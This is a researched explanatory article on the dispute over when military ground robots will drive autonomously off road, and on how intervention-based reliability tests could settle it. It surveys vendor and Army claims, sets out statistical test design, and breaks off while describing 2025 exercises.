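# How soon military ground vehicles will drive themselves cross-country: the dispute and how to settle it

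## Autonomous cross-country driving and what each side predicts

An uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with no one aboard. Soldiers drive most military UGVs by teleoperation, which means from a distance over a radio or cable link. Armies want to eliminate the link because an enemy can jam it and it ties up at least one person per vehicle. A UGV without the link needs cross-country autonomy, which is onboard software that can drive it over natural terrain without a road or a prerecorded route.

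People who build, buy and study military ground vehicles disagree about how soon they will drive themselves cross-country. In June 2026 Byron Boots, chief executive of the Seattle startup Overland AI, told reporters that "tech maturity is really there" (Seck, *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*, 2026). His company had just won the $20 million contract from the Marine Corps. A year earlier the US Army had stopped its Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV), a program dating from 2019 for an uncrewed fighting vehicle. The Army cited spending priorities, but one of the generals responsible had already said publicly that soldiers had to step in a lot.

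The dispute is only about driving. Whether a machine may fire a weapon on its own is a separate question, because a vehicle can drive without help and still leave every shot to a person. In October 2026 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran four UGVs as a team over rolling ground at Fort Knox, Kentucky, where they searched for a simulated enemy. A human operator had to approve any engagement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*.

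### How a vehicle drives itself, and why open country is hard

Driving software repeats one loop many times a second, each time with new sensor data. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings. The software then locates the vehicle by GPS or, if there is no signal, by adding up wheel turns, accelerations and the apparent movement of things in view. Small errors accumulate in this second method, so the estimated position drifts. Next, the software divides the terrain ahead into cells and gives each one a penalty, which is low for short grass, high for a boulder and prohibitive for a drop. A planner compares many possible paths and chooses the one with the lowest total penalty among those the vehicle can physically follow. A controller turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

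On a road, builders have already done much of this work by levelling and clearing the surface and painting lines on it. Sacra's *Off-road Autonomy Requires Field Data*, a summary of an interview with an executive at the driving-software company Forterra, lists lane lines, traffic rules and huge repeatable datasets among the things developers of road vehicles can rely on. Ethan Stump, an autonomy scientist at the Army Research Laboratory, says in the U.S. Army's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (2026) that much commercial software assumes infrastructure such as roads, which Army environments do not always have. Off road, the main thing the software loses is its basis for judging how hard or risky the ground is to cross.

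Tall grass, for example, reflects laser pulses much as a solid surface does, so a vehicle whose software counts every reflection as an obstacle will stop at the edge of every meadow. If engineers program the software to ignore grass, the vehicle will eventually hit a stump hidden in the grass.

A ditch is worse, because very little of it is visible from a distance. If a sensor at height *h* is a distance *d* from a ditch of width *w*, the near edge hides all but the top *h* × *w* / *d* of the far wall. For a sensor 2 metres up and a ditch 1 metre wide, this visible strip is 20 centimetres tall at 10 metres, about 10 centimetres at 21 metres and under 3 centimetres at 73 metres. A vehicle needs roughly those last two distances to stop from 40 and 80 kilometres an hour, assuming half a second of delay and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared on loose ground. A lidar with beams a tenth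 of a degree apart will put two or three of them on the strip at 21 metres. At 73 metres the beams are about 13 centimetres apart, and most scans will miss the strip altogether. A vehicle that can detect the ditch in time to stop at 40 kilometres an hour may therefore fail to do so at 80, even with the same software.

Better cameras and lidar do not solve the problem of mud that looks firm, because they do not measure how much weight the soil will bear. A dry crust over wet clay has the same shape and nearly the same color as ground that is dry all the way down. A patch may support a light buggy but not a loaded truck, or the first vehicle in a column but not the fifth.

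Engineers can make the software more cautious, but it will then react more often to things that are not hazards. Breaking Defense (2024) described a US military trial of robotic trucks, in heat and sand, in which the software registered speed bumps and bridges as obstacles. The trucks then dropped out of robotic mode or stopped, and a human driver had to deal with the hazard. Each of these events is an intervention, meaning that a person has to take over, correct or free a vehicle that was driving itself. Speed bumps and bridges are everyday features of a road, and natural terrain has far more features that the software could misjudge, either by treating harmless ones as obstacles or by missing real hazards.

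The most ambitious recent answer came from RACER, the off-road autonomy program that DARPA launched in 2021. Its software estimates what lies beyond the sensors' view. DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) compares this to a driver who does not brake at the top of a hill, because roads seldom end at the crest, but slows down on seeing a badly parked car and some traffic cones. The software combines sensor evidence with what the model has learned from earlier terrain, and the vehicle drives more cautiously when the two leave the matter uncertain. This permits higher speeds than a system that reacts only to what is directly ahead. It also means that the planned path partly crosses ground the software has only estimated, and the quality of the estimate depends on how much the new terrain resembles the old.

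### Those who say it is ready, or nearly

Overland AI makes the boldest claims. Boots and others founded the company in 2022 from research at the University of Washington, and it developed its software in RACER. In *Overland AI Is the First Ground Autonomy Company to Prime a Production*, Boots, Bonk and colleagues (2026) call the company's vehicles "fully autonomous". They write that the vehicles cross unforgiving terrain by sensing it, without GPS and under constant jamming, and that one operator can position several vehicles. They also write that the government designed every test to break the technology and that the technology outperformed, but they give no test results.

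In June Boots would not confirm which model the Marines were getting, though the announcement carried pictures of the company's ULTRA, which carries about 1,000 pounds. He said only that "about a dozen" vehicles would arrive in about nine months, so around March 2027. Some months later Schlosser (2026), in *Overland AI unveils IBEX, a new autonomous ground vehicle*, identified the Marines' model as the new IBEX, which carries 2,000 pounds. Weight affects braking and how far a vehicle sinks into the ground, so the lighter ULTRA's record would only partly apply to IBEX.

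"Maturity" has a technical meaning in defense work, where it is rated on a nine-step scale of technology readiness levels. At level 6 a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, and at level 9 the system has proved itself in real operations. In 2023, according to the U.S. Army, Boots rated his team's RACER prototype at level 5 to 6. If his remark of June 2026 meant something near the top of the scale, the natural evidence would be an operational test, a formal trial in which ordinary troops use a system under realistic conditions. Boots pointed instead to exercises with airborne units and to "extremely high demand" from the Army and Marines. The exercises are some evidence of maturity, but the demand is evidence of what commanders want.

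Stuart Young, who managed RACER, made claims nearly as broad when the program ended in January 2026. DARPA reported that in the final tests its vehicles crossed complex terrain "without human intervention", and that its software could run on any vehicle with suitable sensors, without GPS or maps made in advance. Young said robots could take over the scouting that soldiers now do 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory, and that retraining the software for new ground now took a day instead of weeks. Earlier in the program he had told Army Technology that he wanted vehicles whose off-road speed depended only on sensor performance, mechanical constraints and safety. In its closing account, DARPA promises "mission-relevant speeds", but neither statement gives a figure for speed. The account is also partly a sales document, since DARPA uses it to recommend the technology to private equity firms.

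Forterra bases its case on vehicles already in use. *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the company's AutoDrive software is on more than 200 vehicles in active service and that, according to a spokesperson, Forterra had completed 88 missions to evacuate wounded Ukrainian soldiers from the front. These figures are large for this field, but the article doesn't distinguish vehicles that drive cross-country from those that keep to roads and tracks, or specify how much of each evacuation the software drove rather than a person.

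Scout AI, a California startup, instead trains large models that turn camera images and written instructions into actions, without lidar. Its chief executive, Colby Adcock, promoted a light UGV of this type, NOMAD, in Defense and Munitions, which is described there as driving itself beyond the operator's line of sight. Scout AI (2026) then announced a demonstration in central California in which a commander stated a goal in ordinary language and the software directed a ground vehicle and several aircraft, on real hardware and without manual driving.

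Forterra's chief growth officer, Scott Sanders, doubts that approach. In the interview that Sacra summarizes, he said that generative AI probably cannot drive well off road "because the datasets do not exist". Sacra's interpretation is that a military vehicle must respond the same way every time to be tested and certified, which favors firms with years of driving in the field. Sanders has a commercial interest in this view because he sells the rival product, but his argument still has substance. It also shows that the optimists disagree about why they will succeed.

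Some Army offices have set target dates. In August 2025 the Army gave Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI contracts worth about $15.5 million in total to fit their software to an existing infantry vehicle, under an effort called UxS. Defense Daily's *Forterra, Overland AI, Scout AI Nab Army Contracts For Autonomous Ground Vehicles* gives May 2026 as the date for handing prototypes to soldiers. Forterra (2025) described the Army's aim as a system able to operate across all "operational design domains", an engineering term for the sets of conditions that software is designed to handle. Also in August 2025, Lieutenant General Robert Rasch, then head of the Army's rapid capabilities office, told reporters that the Army planned to put commercial software into two platoons' worth of robots. Soldiers would use them at the National Training Center in California between October and December 2026, according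 to Breaking Defense's *Army negotiating contract for autonomy software for robotic initiative* (2025). Enthusiasm higher up has grown since then, and in October 2026 the Army announced an autonomous warfare command and ordered the creation of autonomous units, according to Aviation Week's *Debrief*.

### Those who doubt it

The skeptics include Major General Glenn Dean, who ran Army ground combat programs. In November 2024 he called the RCV's autonomy technology "not that great" and said it needed "a lot of interventions where the soldier has to step in", as Minadeo reported in *Army Robotic Combat Vehicle faces a challenge on two fronts* (2024). After an Army assessment of off-road software that June, another official had said that industry was nowhere near where people thought. Both officials had seen the vehicles run and had no product to sell, but their judgments are two years old and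 predate the final RACER experiments.

Officials and analysts have since voiced narrower doubts. Rasch himself raised one in August 2025, when he asked how the Army could make control easy enough that he would not need four operators for a single robot. He said he wanted one operator for four robots "with their payloads", which would be a sixteenfold cut in operators per robot. Not all of that cut concerns driving, since somebody also has to work the cameras and weapons, and Rasch did not say how much of it does.

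In December 2025, Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, expressed more doubt about the Army's autonomy programs than about the technology. He confirmed in Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts* (2025) that the Army had abandoned the driving software it had spent years writing for itself, and warned that some newer programs might not survive a review. But he said some vendors were "really, really good at off-road autonomy" and others were good at driving on roads, which he also considered very hard because traffic has so many rules. He wanted to match firms to particular missions, such as breaching and reconnaissance.

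In 2026 the cautious commentators mostly describe a gap without measuring it. Stump said the laboratory's successes showed that the hard problems could be solved, but also spoke of "gaps in operational ground autonomy" that the Army still needed to understand. Harper (2026), in *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*, observes that the Pentagon has had more trouble fielding UGVs than air or sea drones, partly because of rough terrain and the many kinds of obstacle. Overland AI's founders concede that ground autonomy "has advanced more slowly" but say this is changing. An analysis for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that Ukrainian crews still need backup radios, airborne relays and ways to work around lost signals, while autonomous navigation for their vehicles remains in development.

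So skeptics' recent statements are worded more mildly than those of 2024. This may be partly because the technology has improved, and partly because Army contracts and careers now depend on the programs, and officials in that position seldom volunteer that a technology is "not that great".

### Those who would field robots first

Some writers think the dispute matters less than both sides believe. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that Ukraine went from one-off experiments to thousands of UGVs in two years, using them to haul supplies and do engineering work through mud and snow. Ukraine did this without waiting for cross-country autonomy. The U.S. Army's *Let's Make Innovative Ideas* makes the case for using UGVs in the American infantry. Some Ukrainian brigades already use uncrewed systems for most of their tactical resupply, and if the enemy destroys one or it gets stuck, the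 loss is relatively cheap. The Pentagon has begun to do the same, although Croxton (2026), in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*, adds that many American vehicles are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys.

This position concerns usefulness, and a person can hold it while believing either Boots or Dean about the software. But it affects how to read their claims. A vehicle that bogs down every week may be acceptable to its owner if it is cheap and carries water, but not if it carries a wounded soldier.

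### What a forecast has to state

"Ready" means something different in each of these claims, and almost no outcome would prove most of them wrong as stated. A forecast of cross-country autonomy can be checked only if it specifies five things.

A forecast of autonomous cross-country driving has to specify the terrain and conditions, because dry desert in daylight and wet forest at night are different tasks. It needs a speed and a distance, because a vehicle that is safe at 40 kilometres an hour may not detect the same hazard in time at 80. It must also specify whether a person sets a destination and walks away or watches a video feed with a hand near the stop button, since that role determines the supervision ratio, the number of vehicles one person can oversee at once. The forecast must include how often the vehicle may fail, usually measured as the mean distance between interventions, which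 is the kilometres driven autonomously divided by the number of interventions. Finally, it needs a date by which it can be judged right or wrong.

The table sets the main public statements against these five requirements. An empty cell means that the statement gives nothing for it.

| Speaker and source | Terrain and conditions | Speed and distance | Human's role | Permitted failure rate | Date |
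|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overland AI, in Seck and Boots and colleagues | "A very wide range" of terrain; no GPS, constant jamming | | One operator positions several vehicles | | Delivery around March 2027 |
| DARPA, on RACER | Complex off-road terrain; no GPS or advance maps | "Mission-relevant speeds"; scouting 12–15 km ahead | Soldiers assign the task; no intervention | | Achieved by late 2025 |
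| Forterra, in Ceder | Front line in Ukraine, for the evacuations | | | | In service by October 2026 |
| Scout AI | "Mission-relevant terrain", central California | | Commander states an aim; no manual driving | | Demonstrated by February 2026 |
| Army UxS effort, in Forterra and Defense Daily | All operational design domains | | Soldiers can intervene | | Prototypes to soldiers in May 2026 |
| Rasch, in Breaking Defense | National Training Center | | One operator for four robots, as a goal | | October–December 2026 |
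| Dean, in Minadeo | | | Soldiers step in "a lot" | | As of November 2024 |

The failure column is empty because none of these speakers, including the skeptic, gave a figure in public, though contracts and test plans may contain some. Dean's "a lot" might mean once a kilometre or once an hour, and he did not say what rate would have satisfied him. The speed column is also nearly empty.

Official plans have the same gap. According to Harper's description of the notice for GroundBreaker 1, a demonstration scheduled for mid-October 2026 in North Dakota, the Pentagon wants "autonomous obstacle avoidance" and all-terrain mobility, and troops will judge usability in realistic field conditions. A teleoperated vehicle that brakes by itself in front of a tree could meet much of this, so passing would not show an outsider whether the vehicle can drive cross-country alone.

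### How much of the quarrel the blanks explain

DARPA's phrase "without human intervention" and Dean's complaint about interventions could describe the same vehicle. Suppose a vehicle needs help once every 15 kilometres on average, with trouble equally likely anywhere along the way. It will finish a 15-kilometre scouting run unaided a little more than a third of the time. An agency can truthfully report unaided runs, and a general can truthfully say that his soldiers keep having to rescue it. If the average were 150 kilometres, about nine runs in ten would succeed and the general would have much less to complain about. Both statements could still be made about either vehicle, so readers can't tell which one is being described unless someone publishes the average distance between interventions.

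The two men were also talking about different machines. Dean meant a fighting vehicle that was supposed to keep up with armored units, while the RACER vehicles that soldiers sent out to scout were light off-road buggies. The promises about supervision also describe different tasks. Overland AI's operator *positions* several vehicles, which could mean sending them one at a time to places where they then sit still, whereas Rasch wanted one person to control four robots and everything mounted on them.

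The argument relies on Ukraine more than the evidence there justifies. In June Boots mentioned the spread of UGVs there in the same sentence as the maturity of the technology. In August he and his co-founders wrote that the typical UGV "requires remote control or tele-operation", and offered their own vehicles as the remedy. The August statement matches the Lowy Institute's account and undercuts the June one. Thousands of teleoperated robots show that armies can use ground robots, but they are weak evidence that software can drive one across a field.

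Even with every blank filled in, the two sides would still disagree about robustness. A robust vehicle is reliable with ordinary soldiers in charge, in terrain, weather and light for which nobody tuned the software. Young's one-day retraining is impressive compared with the weeks it used to take, but it implies that unfamiliar ground may require retraining, along with data from that ground and someone able to do the work. Sanders thinks only years of field driving will supply the data, while Scout AI is betting that large learned models won't need those years. The Army's goal has also narrowed. In August 2025, by Forterra's account, it wanted software for every operating condition, but by December Miller was talking about the right company for each mission. The narrower goal is easier to reach, and a vendor could meet it even if the broad claim that combat vehicles can drive themselves across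 open country remained false.

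## How to measure whether a vehicle drives reliably off road

To measure how often a vehicle fails off road, a tester first defines an intervention and chooses terrain that the developer has not seen. The developer then freezes the software, and the tester counts interventions as the vehicle drives. Finally, the tester reports the average distance between interventions and a lower bound, which is the shortest average that is plausible given the count. A developer could make the result look better at any of these steps without improving the vehicle.

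### Running a fair test

Changing what counts as an intervention can change the result several-fold. *EponaX* (2026), a paper on driving software for cars, reports 64 interventions in about 240 kilometres of city driving in Shanghai, and attributes 12 of them to wide turns and other safety problems. That is one intervention about every 4 kilometres if all are counted, or one every 20 kilometres if only those 12 are.

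Off-road researchers don't share a definition of an intervention either. *FLINT* (Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues, 2026) counts every interval in which the operator switches off autonomous mode, for whatever reason. *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (2023) counts the maneuvers a safety operator makes because the software has made a bad or dangerous decision. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026), which includes trials of an all-terrain vehicle, is narrower still, counting an intervention only when the vehicle is about to enter terrain that could wreck it or has committed to a route it can finish only by doubling back. Read literally, that definition excludes a vehicle that stops at the edge of a meadow and waits for help.

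A military user needs to count every takeover, because each one occupies a soldier. A takeover should count as one intervention, lasting from the moment a person steps in until the vehicle drives itself again. New instructions that steer the vehicle around trouble should also count, because otherwise an operator could guide it past every obstacle with new waypoints and report no interventions.

Testers can sort the events by cause afterwards. In *PIVOT*, Jiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separate stops at ground the robot could not cross from needless stops. One of the justified stops was at a closed gate, where a human driver would also have had to get out. Bonilla and colleagues worked by hand from recordings to separate brief corrections from takeovers after the software misjudged the ground. In a test with a contract at stake, someone other than the developer should sort the events and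 publish the total alongside the count for each cause.

The test terrain must be new to both the software and its developers. Majhor and Bos (2025), in *Performance Characterization of a Point-Cloud-Based Path Planner in Off-Road Terrain*, report that their robot succeeded in all 30 field trials. However, they had first driven it around the area by remote control to build a map, and it had satellite positioning accurate to centimetres during the trials. That was reasonable for a study of path planning alone, but a scout vehicle in enemy territory would have neither advantage. The surest way to keep the routes unfamiliar is to draw start and end points at random from a map of a large training area after the developer has delivered the software. The tester should also decide in advance how much of the driving will be at night, in rain and in dust.

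The developer may not change anything between delivery and the last run. Stuart Young's claim that RACER's software can be retrained in a day complicates this rule. A tester could allow retraining, but the test would then measure the retraining too. Soldiers would have to collect the data themselves, the day spent retraining would count against the mission, and the count would restart from zero with the new version.

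The tester also sets the total distance beforehand, because anyone who can stop at any time will usually find a moment when the figures look good. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) splits each log into autonomous and manual stretches to keep manual driving out of the average. Otherwise, the software would get credit for the hard kilometres a person drove.

All runs have to stay in the data. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), on walking robots that survey trees, leaves out missions without interventions when it examines the spacing between interventions. That is harmless in a study of the interventions themselves, but a reliability figure calculated this way would make the robot look worse than it is. A developer would be more tempted to drop the bad runs, for instance by blaming a failure on a loose cable.

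### How much driving proves a claim

The simplest model assumes that interventions come at random, with a mean spacing of *M* kilometres, and that each kilometre is as risky as any other. The chance of finishing *d* kilometres without an intervention is then exp(−*d*/*M*). On the 15-kilometre scouting run, a vehicle with *M* = 10 kilometres succeeds 22% of the time. It needs an *M* of about 142 kilometres, more than nine times the length of the run, to succeed 90% of the time.

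Suppose a vehicle drives 229 kilometres without an intervention. If its true *M* were 142 kilometres, the chance of it driving that far without one would be exp(−229/142), or 20%. A vehicle with a lower *M* would have a smaller chance. The tester can therefore say with 80% confidence that *M* is at least 142 kilometres. The distance a vehicle must drive without an intervention to demonstrate a given *M* is *M* × ln(1/(1−*C*)), where *C* is the confidence level. Demonstrating the same *M* with 90% confidence takes 328 kilometres, or about 22 hours at 15 kilometres an hour.

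Most tests will include some interventions. With *n* interventions in *D* kilometres, the lower bound on *M* is 2*D*/χ²(*C*; 2*n*+2). The denominator is a value of the chi-squared distribution with 2*n*+2 degrees of freedom, which a spreadsheet can calculate. The table gives the distance a vehicle must drive to demonstrate an *M* of 142 kilometres.

| Interventions during the test | Distance for 80% confidence | Distance for 90% confidence |
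|---|---|---|
| 0 | 229 km | 328 km |
| 1 | 426 km | 554 km |
| 2 | 609 km | 758 km |
| 5 | 1,126 km | 1,320 km |

An average reported without a lower bound can mislead badly when the vehicle has needed help only a few times. A vehicle that needs help once in a 100-kilometre test averages 100 kilometres for each time it needs help, which implies an 86% chance of finishing the scouting run. But the 80% lower bound on that average is only 33 kilometres, which implies a 64% chance. If the vehicle needs no help during the test, only the bound can be calculated.

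Small counts also make it hard to tell which of two programs is better. When Bonilla and colleagues tested two programs on a route of about 1.1 kilometres, the one that had learned from recorded drives needed three interventions and the one trained on human labels needed seven. If the programs were equally good, chance alone would split ten interventions at least that unevenly about a third of the time.

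The shortest test in the table, 229 kilometres with no interventions, is hard for even a good vehicle to pass. A vehicle whose true *M* is 142 kilometres has only a 20% chance of passing, and it would need an *M* of about 1,030 kilometres to pass four times in five. If the tester plans 609 kilometres and permits two interventions, a vehicle with an *M* of about 400 kilometres will pass four times in five, and the buyer still has 80% assurance. The longer test takes another 25 hours of driving but is much less likely to reject a good vehicle by bad luck.

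These distances apply to one kind of terrain. If the buyer wants the same assurance separately for desert, forest, farmland and snow, the vehicle must drive four times as far, or at least 916 kilometres at 80% confidence. Driving 229 kilometres spread over all four would support a claim about that mixture, but nearly all the risk could still lie in the forest.

### Why self-driving cars face a harder version

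*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, used essentially the same formula to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars are no worse. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same cars roughly 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide the evidence.

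The same arithmetic gives a much shorter test for off-road interventions. Interventions spaced 142 kilometres apart on average, as a buyer might require, are about a million times more frequent than road deaths. One vehicle can complete the 609-kilometre test in about 41 hours of driving, or a few vehicles can share the distance. Cost is therefore a weak excuse for a missing intervention figure.

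Precise estimates take longer, especially for good vehicles. Counting 96 interventions takes about 960 kilometres of driving if the vehicle needs help every 10 kilometres, but almost 13,700 if it needs help every 142. A tester can therefore identify a poor vehicle quickly. RAND's problem also applies in full to rare accidents, such as a vehicle running over a soldier. To show with 95% confidence that this happens less than once in 100,000 kilometres, a tester would need about 300,000 kilometres of driving without a case.

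### What each measure hides

Mean distance between interventions counts a two-second steering correction the same as a rollover, and it doesn't measure speed. Jiao and colleagues added a large vision-language model to software that judged terrain only by its shape, so that the robot would recognize obstacles it could push through, such as tall grass. The robot then needed far less help, but it took 65 minutes instead of 45 to complete the 1,277-metre lap, and both times are slower than walking pace.

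Companies may prefer to quote the share of the distance that the software drove, which looks high because takeovers are usually short. In the same trials that share reached 97%, although the robot still needed a person to take over three times per lap. Quoting the longest unaided drive makes a vehicle look even more reliable. If interventions come at random, the longest of ten gaps between them is on average almost three times the mean gap.

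Commanders care most about mission completion, but a completion rate means little without the length of the mission. In simulation, the robot Majhor and Bos tested succeeded in 98% of trials between points about 35 metres apart. A 15-kilometre run is about 430 such legs, and a vehicle with a 2% chance of failure on each would finish about once in 6,000 attempts. Completion is a good measure if the test missions are as long as the real ones. A vehicle that finishes 22 out of 22 runs of 15 kilometres each has shown a completion rate of at least 90% with 90% confidence. Those runs total 330 kilometres, practically the same as the distance formula requires. The completion rate doesn't show how close the vehicle came to disaster along the way.

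Average speed can be compared with a human driver's on the same course, which removes some of the effect of easy terrain. DARPA's *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* (2020) put the highest average speed of earlier military software in complex terrain at 2.5 metres per second, or 9 kilometres an hour. RACER's first aim was to match an M1 Abrams tank, whose off-road average Young estimated at about 28 kilometres an hour, according to the military communications association AFCEA. HSToday reports that the program's second phase requires double the first phase's target speeds, over longer courses and with fewer interventions. Requiring higher speed and fewer interventions together is sound, because a developer can usually improve one by sacrificing the other.

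Speed alone can reward recklessness. A vehicle that ignores ditches will be faster than one that slows to walking pace for each of them, until it reaches a deep ditch. Measured speed also depends on which time is counted. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors* includes the time a person spends correcting the vehicle, so a takeover lowers the software's measured speed as well as adding to its takeover count.

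The supervision ratio comes closest to measuring how many fewer people an army would need. The share of an operator's time spent helping vehicles drive is the number of vehicles, times their speed, times the length of an intervention, divided by *M*, the average distance between interventions. Four vehicles travelling at 15 kilometres an hour cover a total of 60 kilometres in an hour. If *M* is 10 kilometres, they need help six times in that hour. At three minutes each, the interventions take 18 minutes, or 30% of one operator's time.

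Even then, a vehicle may have to wait for help, perhaps in view of the enemy. While the operator helps one vehicle, the other three cover 2.25 kilometres between them, and there is a 20% chance that at least one of them will also need help. At *M* = 1 kilometre, the four vehicles would need three hours of help every hour, so driving alone would require three people. At 142 kilometres, helping them would take about 2% of one operator's time. Lieutenant General Rasch's goal of one operator for four robots therefore depends heavily on the unpublished figure, even without counting the work of operating cameras or weapons.

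The ratio also doesn't show what the vehicles are doing, and one soldier can supervise forty robots if they are all parked. Three minutes may be optimistic too, because a remote operator must first work out from a video feed what has gone wrong, and can't pull a vehicle out of a bog from a distance.

### Where the simple model fails

Interventions cluster in practice. In the forest study, the safety operator tended to step in often and briefly, and only in some parts of a mission. The paper describes the spacing as Poisson-distributed, which would normally mean that interventions happened at random and were equally likely throughout a mission, but that doesn't fit the operators' experience well.

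Clustering can change the forecast even when the average stays the same. Suppose a vehicle needs help every 5 kilometres on average on dusty days and never on clear ones. If it drives equal distances in each condition, it averages 10 kilometres between requests for help, and the simple model predicts a 22% chance of finishing a 15-kilometre run without any. If half the days are dusty, the true chance is about 52%, the average of 100% on clear days and 5% on dusty ones, and a commander would want those two figures separately.

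Clustering also makes the confidence bounds too optimistic, because driving over the same ground repeatedly adds less information than driving the same distance over new ground. Jiao and colleagues completed five laps over three days, about 6.4 kilometres in all. The remaining obstacles that required a person were the closed gate, a fallen branch and a human dummy. More laps would show whether the robot handles those three obstacles consistently, but a buyer would learn more from a test in a new wood.

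The mix of terrain affects the result just as much. The same robot needed no help in a parking lot and one intervention every 165 metres in the woods, so its overall average of 413 metres describes neither place. Three more passes through the parking lot would have raised the average to almost 800 metres with no change in the software. On the Shanghai roads, one route had 10.3 safety interventions per 100 kilometres and the other three had about 3.4 each. That gap may be partly chance, because the counts were only six, two, two and two. Even if all four routes were equally hard, one of them would have six or more of the twelve interventions about a fifth of the time.

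Updating the software during a trial also makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a vehicle needs help ten times in 100 kilometres, its engineers fix the cause, and it then drives 50 kilometres without help. The pooled average of 15 kilometres for each time it needed help mixes results from the old and new software. The new version may be far better, but 50 kilometres without help shows only, with 80% confidence, that it can drive an average of at least 31 kilometres before needing help.

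The number of interventions also depends on the safety driver. A nervous driver will step in before the software has had time to correct itself, which raises the count, while a bold one, or one employed by the developer, may wait, which lowers it. On roads, according to Kalra and Paddock, developers can analyze a takeover afterwards to estimate what the car would have done next. This is harder off road, because a simulation has to reproduce how a vehicle weighing several tons interacts with a bush or soft soil. In 2020 DARPA listed these interactions among the things simulators modeled badly, and wrote that real-world demonstration was still the main way to confirm performance.

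Testers can avoid this problem by running the vehicle empty. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test safety rules to autonomous systems, partly because their failures endanger people differently than failures of crewed vehicles do. With people kept well clear, testers could let a cheap UGV continue until it stops, gets stuck or breaks. They would lose some vehicles, but the result wouldn't depend on when a safety driver chose to intervene.

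### What military testers do

The Pentagon has had written procedures for parts of this work for years. The U.S. Army's *Testing of Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2008) covers safety and performance. Its aim is for designers to eliminate hazards or control them to an acceptable level. *Creation of Autonomous Vehicle Testing Scenarios* (2020), from the U.S. Army Aberdeen Test Center, covers the situations in which testers place a vehicle. The US Department of Defense (DoD) has since issued the *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025) for developmental tests, which engineers use to find and fix faults, and a manual (DoD, 2024) for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

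A NATO research group with members from 19 nations designed a more detailed assessment for off-road driving. In *Off-Road Mobility Assessment Methods and Tools for Autonomous Military Ground Systems*, Jayakumar describes a scenario in which two crewed and two uncrewed vehicles scout a route and return to base. The group divided the scenario into 35 segments, including a soft-soil pit, tall grass, a ditch, a steep incline and a place where deer cross. Testers can rearrange a barrier or add an unexpected object, which makes it harder to prepare the software for one fixed course.

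Reporting results by segment prevents a developer from averaging results on a gravel road with those in a bog. The group's list of about 220 metrics is less helpful to a buyer. The metrics range from steering commands to collision distances, and interventions are only one of them, so almost any vehicle will do well on something. CNAS warns that technical measures may not correspond directly to operational performance. The NATO work also began in simulation. Jayakumar describes a virtual demonstration as in progress and says one with real vehicles may follow.

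### Grading the terrain

Testers could compare the mean distance between interventions across trials more easily if they had an agreed scale of terrain difficulty. The nearest thing to such a scale is NATO's standard for its next-generation mobility model, which combines terrain maps with physical models of the vehicle and the soil to map the probability that a particular vehicle can cross each area. DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, says related maps show where a vehicle can travel quickly, slowly or not at all. A tester could use such a map to plan a route with, for example, a third of its length on slow ground.

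Jiao and colleagues grade terrain by measuring a robot's electrical power, vibration and wheel slip as it drives. They scale each measurement from 0 to 1 and average the three to get a reference score. The score is simple and physical, but a tester can compute it only after the drive. The scaling also depends on data from one robot, so a score of 0.4 for that robot is not equivalent to 0.4 for a truck.

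Both methods grade the ground mainly by how hard it is for wheels, tracks and engines, and largely leave out how hard it is for software to recognize that the ground is safe. On the grassy part of the route, the robot could physically cross everything, but the version that judged terrain only by shape drove just 12% of the distance itself. Both methods would therefore grade a firm meadow as easy, even though that software would fail there.

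Until a scale includes perception, testers can send a human driver and a standard piece of software over every route as references. Jiao and colleagues used a software reference. Their shape-only version needed help every 69 metres and their improved version every 413 metres, a sixfold difference on the same ground. The advantage was about tenfold in the woods but little more than threefold beside the buildings, so even a comparison with a reference varies with terrain. Testers therefore have to publish the results for each type of ground, together with the routes, the weather and the human driver's times.

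## What demonstrations and exercises since 2025 show

Since 2025, soldiers have used self-driving vehicles off road in Texas, California, Morocco, Germany and several other places. These exercises are the optimists' best evidence because they took place on rough ground, mostly with soldiers giving the orders, and the vehicles apparently did what the organizers wanted. But the organizers haven't published how far the vehicles drove or how often people had to intervene. The fullest figures for any of this software come from DARPA's tests in Texas in late 2023.

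### Towing a line charge at Fort Hood

In October 2025 the Army's 36th Engineer Brigade practised breaching a minefield at Fort Hood, Texas, with the larger of RACER's two vehicles, the RACER Heavy Platform, which is tracked, 20 feet long and weighs 12 tons. It towed a trailer carrying a line charge, a rope of explosives that a rocket pulls across the minefield. The blast clears a lane 100 metres long, according to Army Recognition's *US Army to test new RACER robot breacher*. Somebody has to bring the charge to the edge of the minefield, often under fire, so this is an obvious job for a vehicle with no one aboard. The job may also require driving off-road. Fletcher (2025), in *Army engineers to integrate unmanned DARPA vehicle to clear mines*, reports that Stuart Young, RACER's manager, expects combat to destroy roads and bridges and wants forces to be able to drive wherever they need to.

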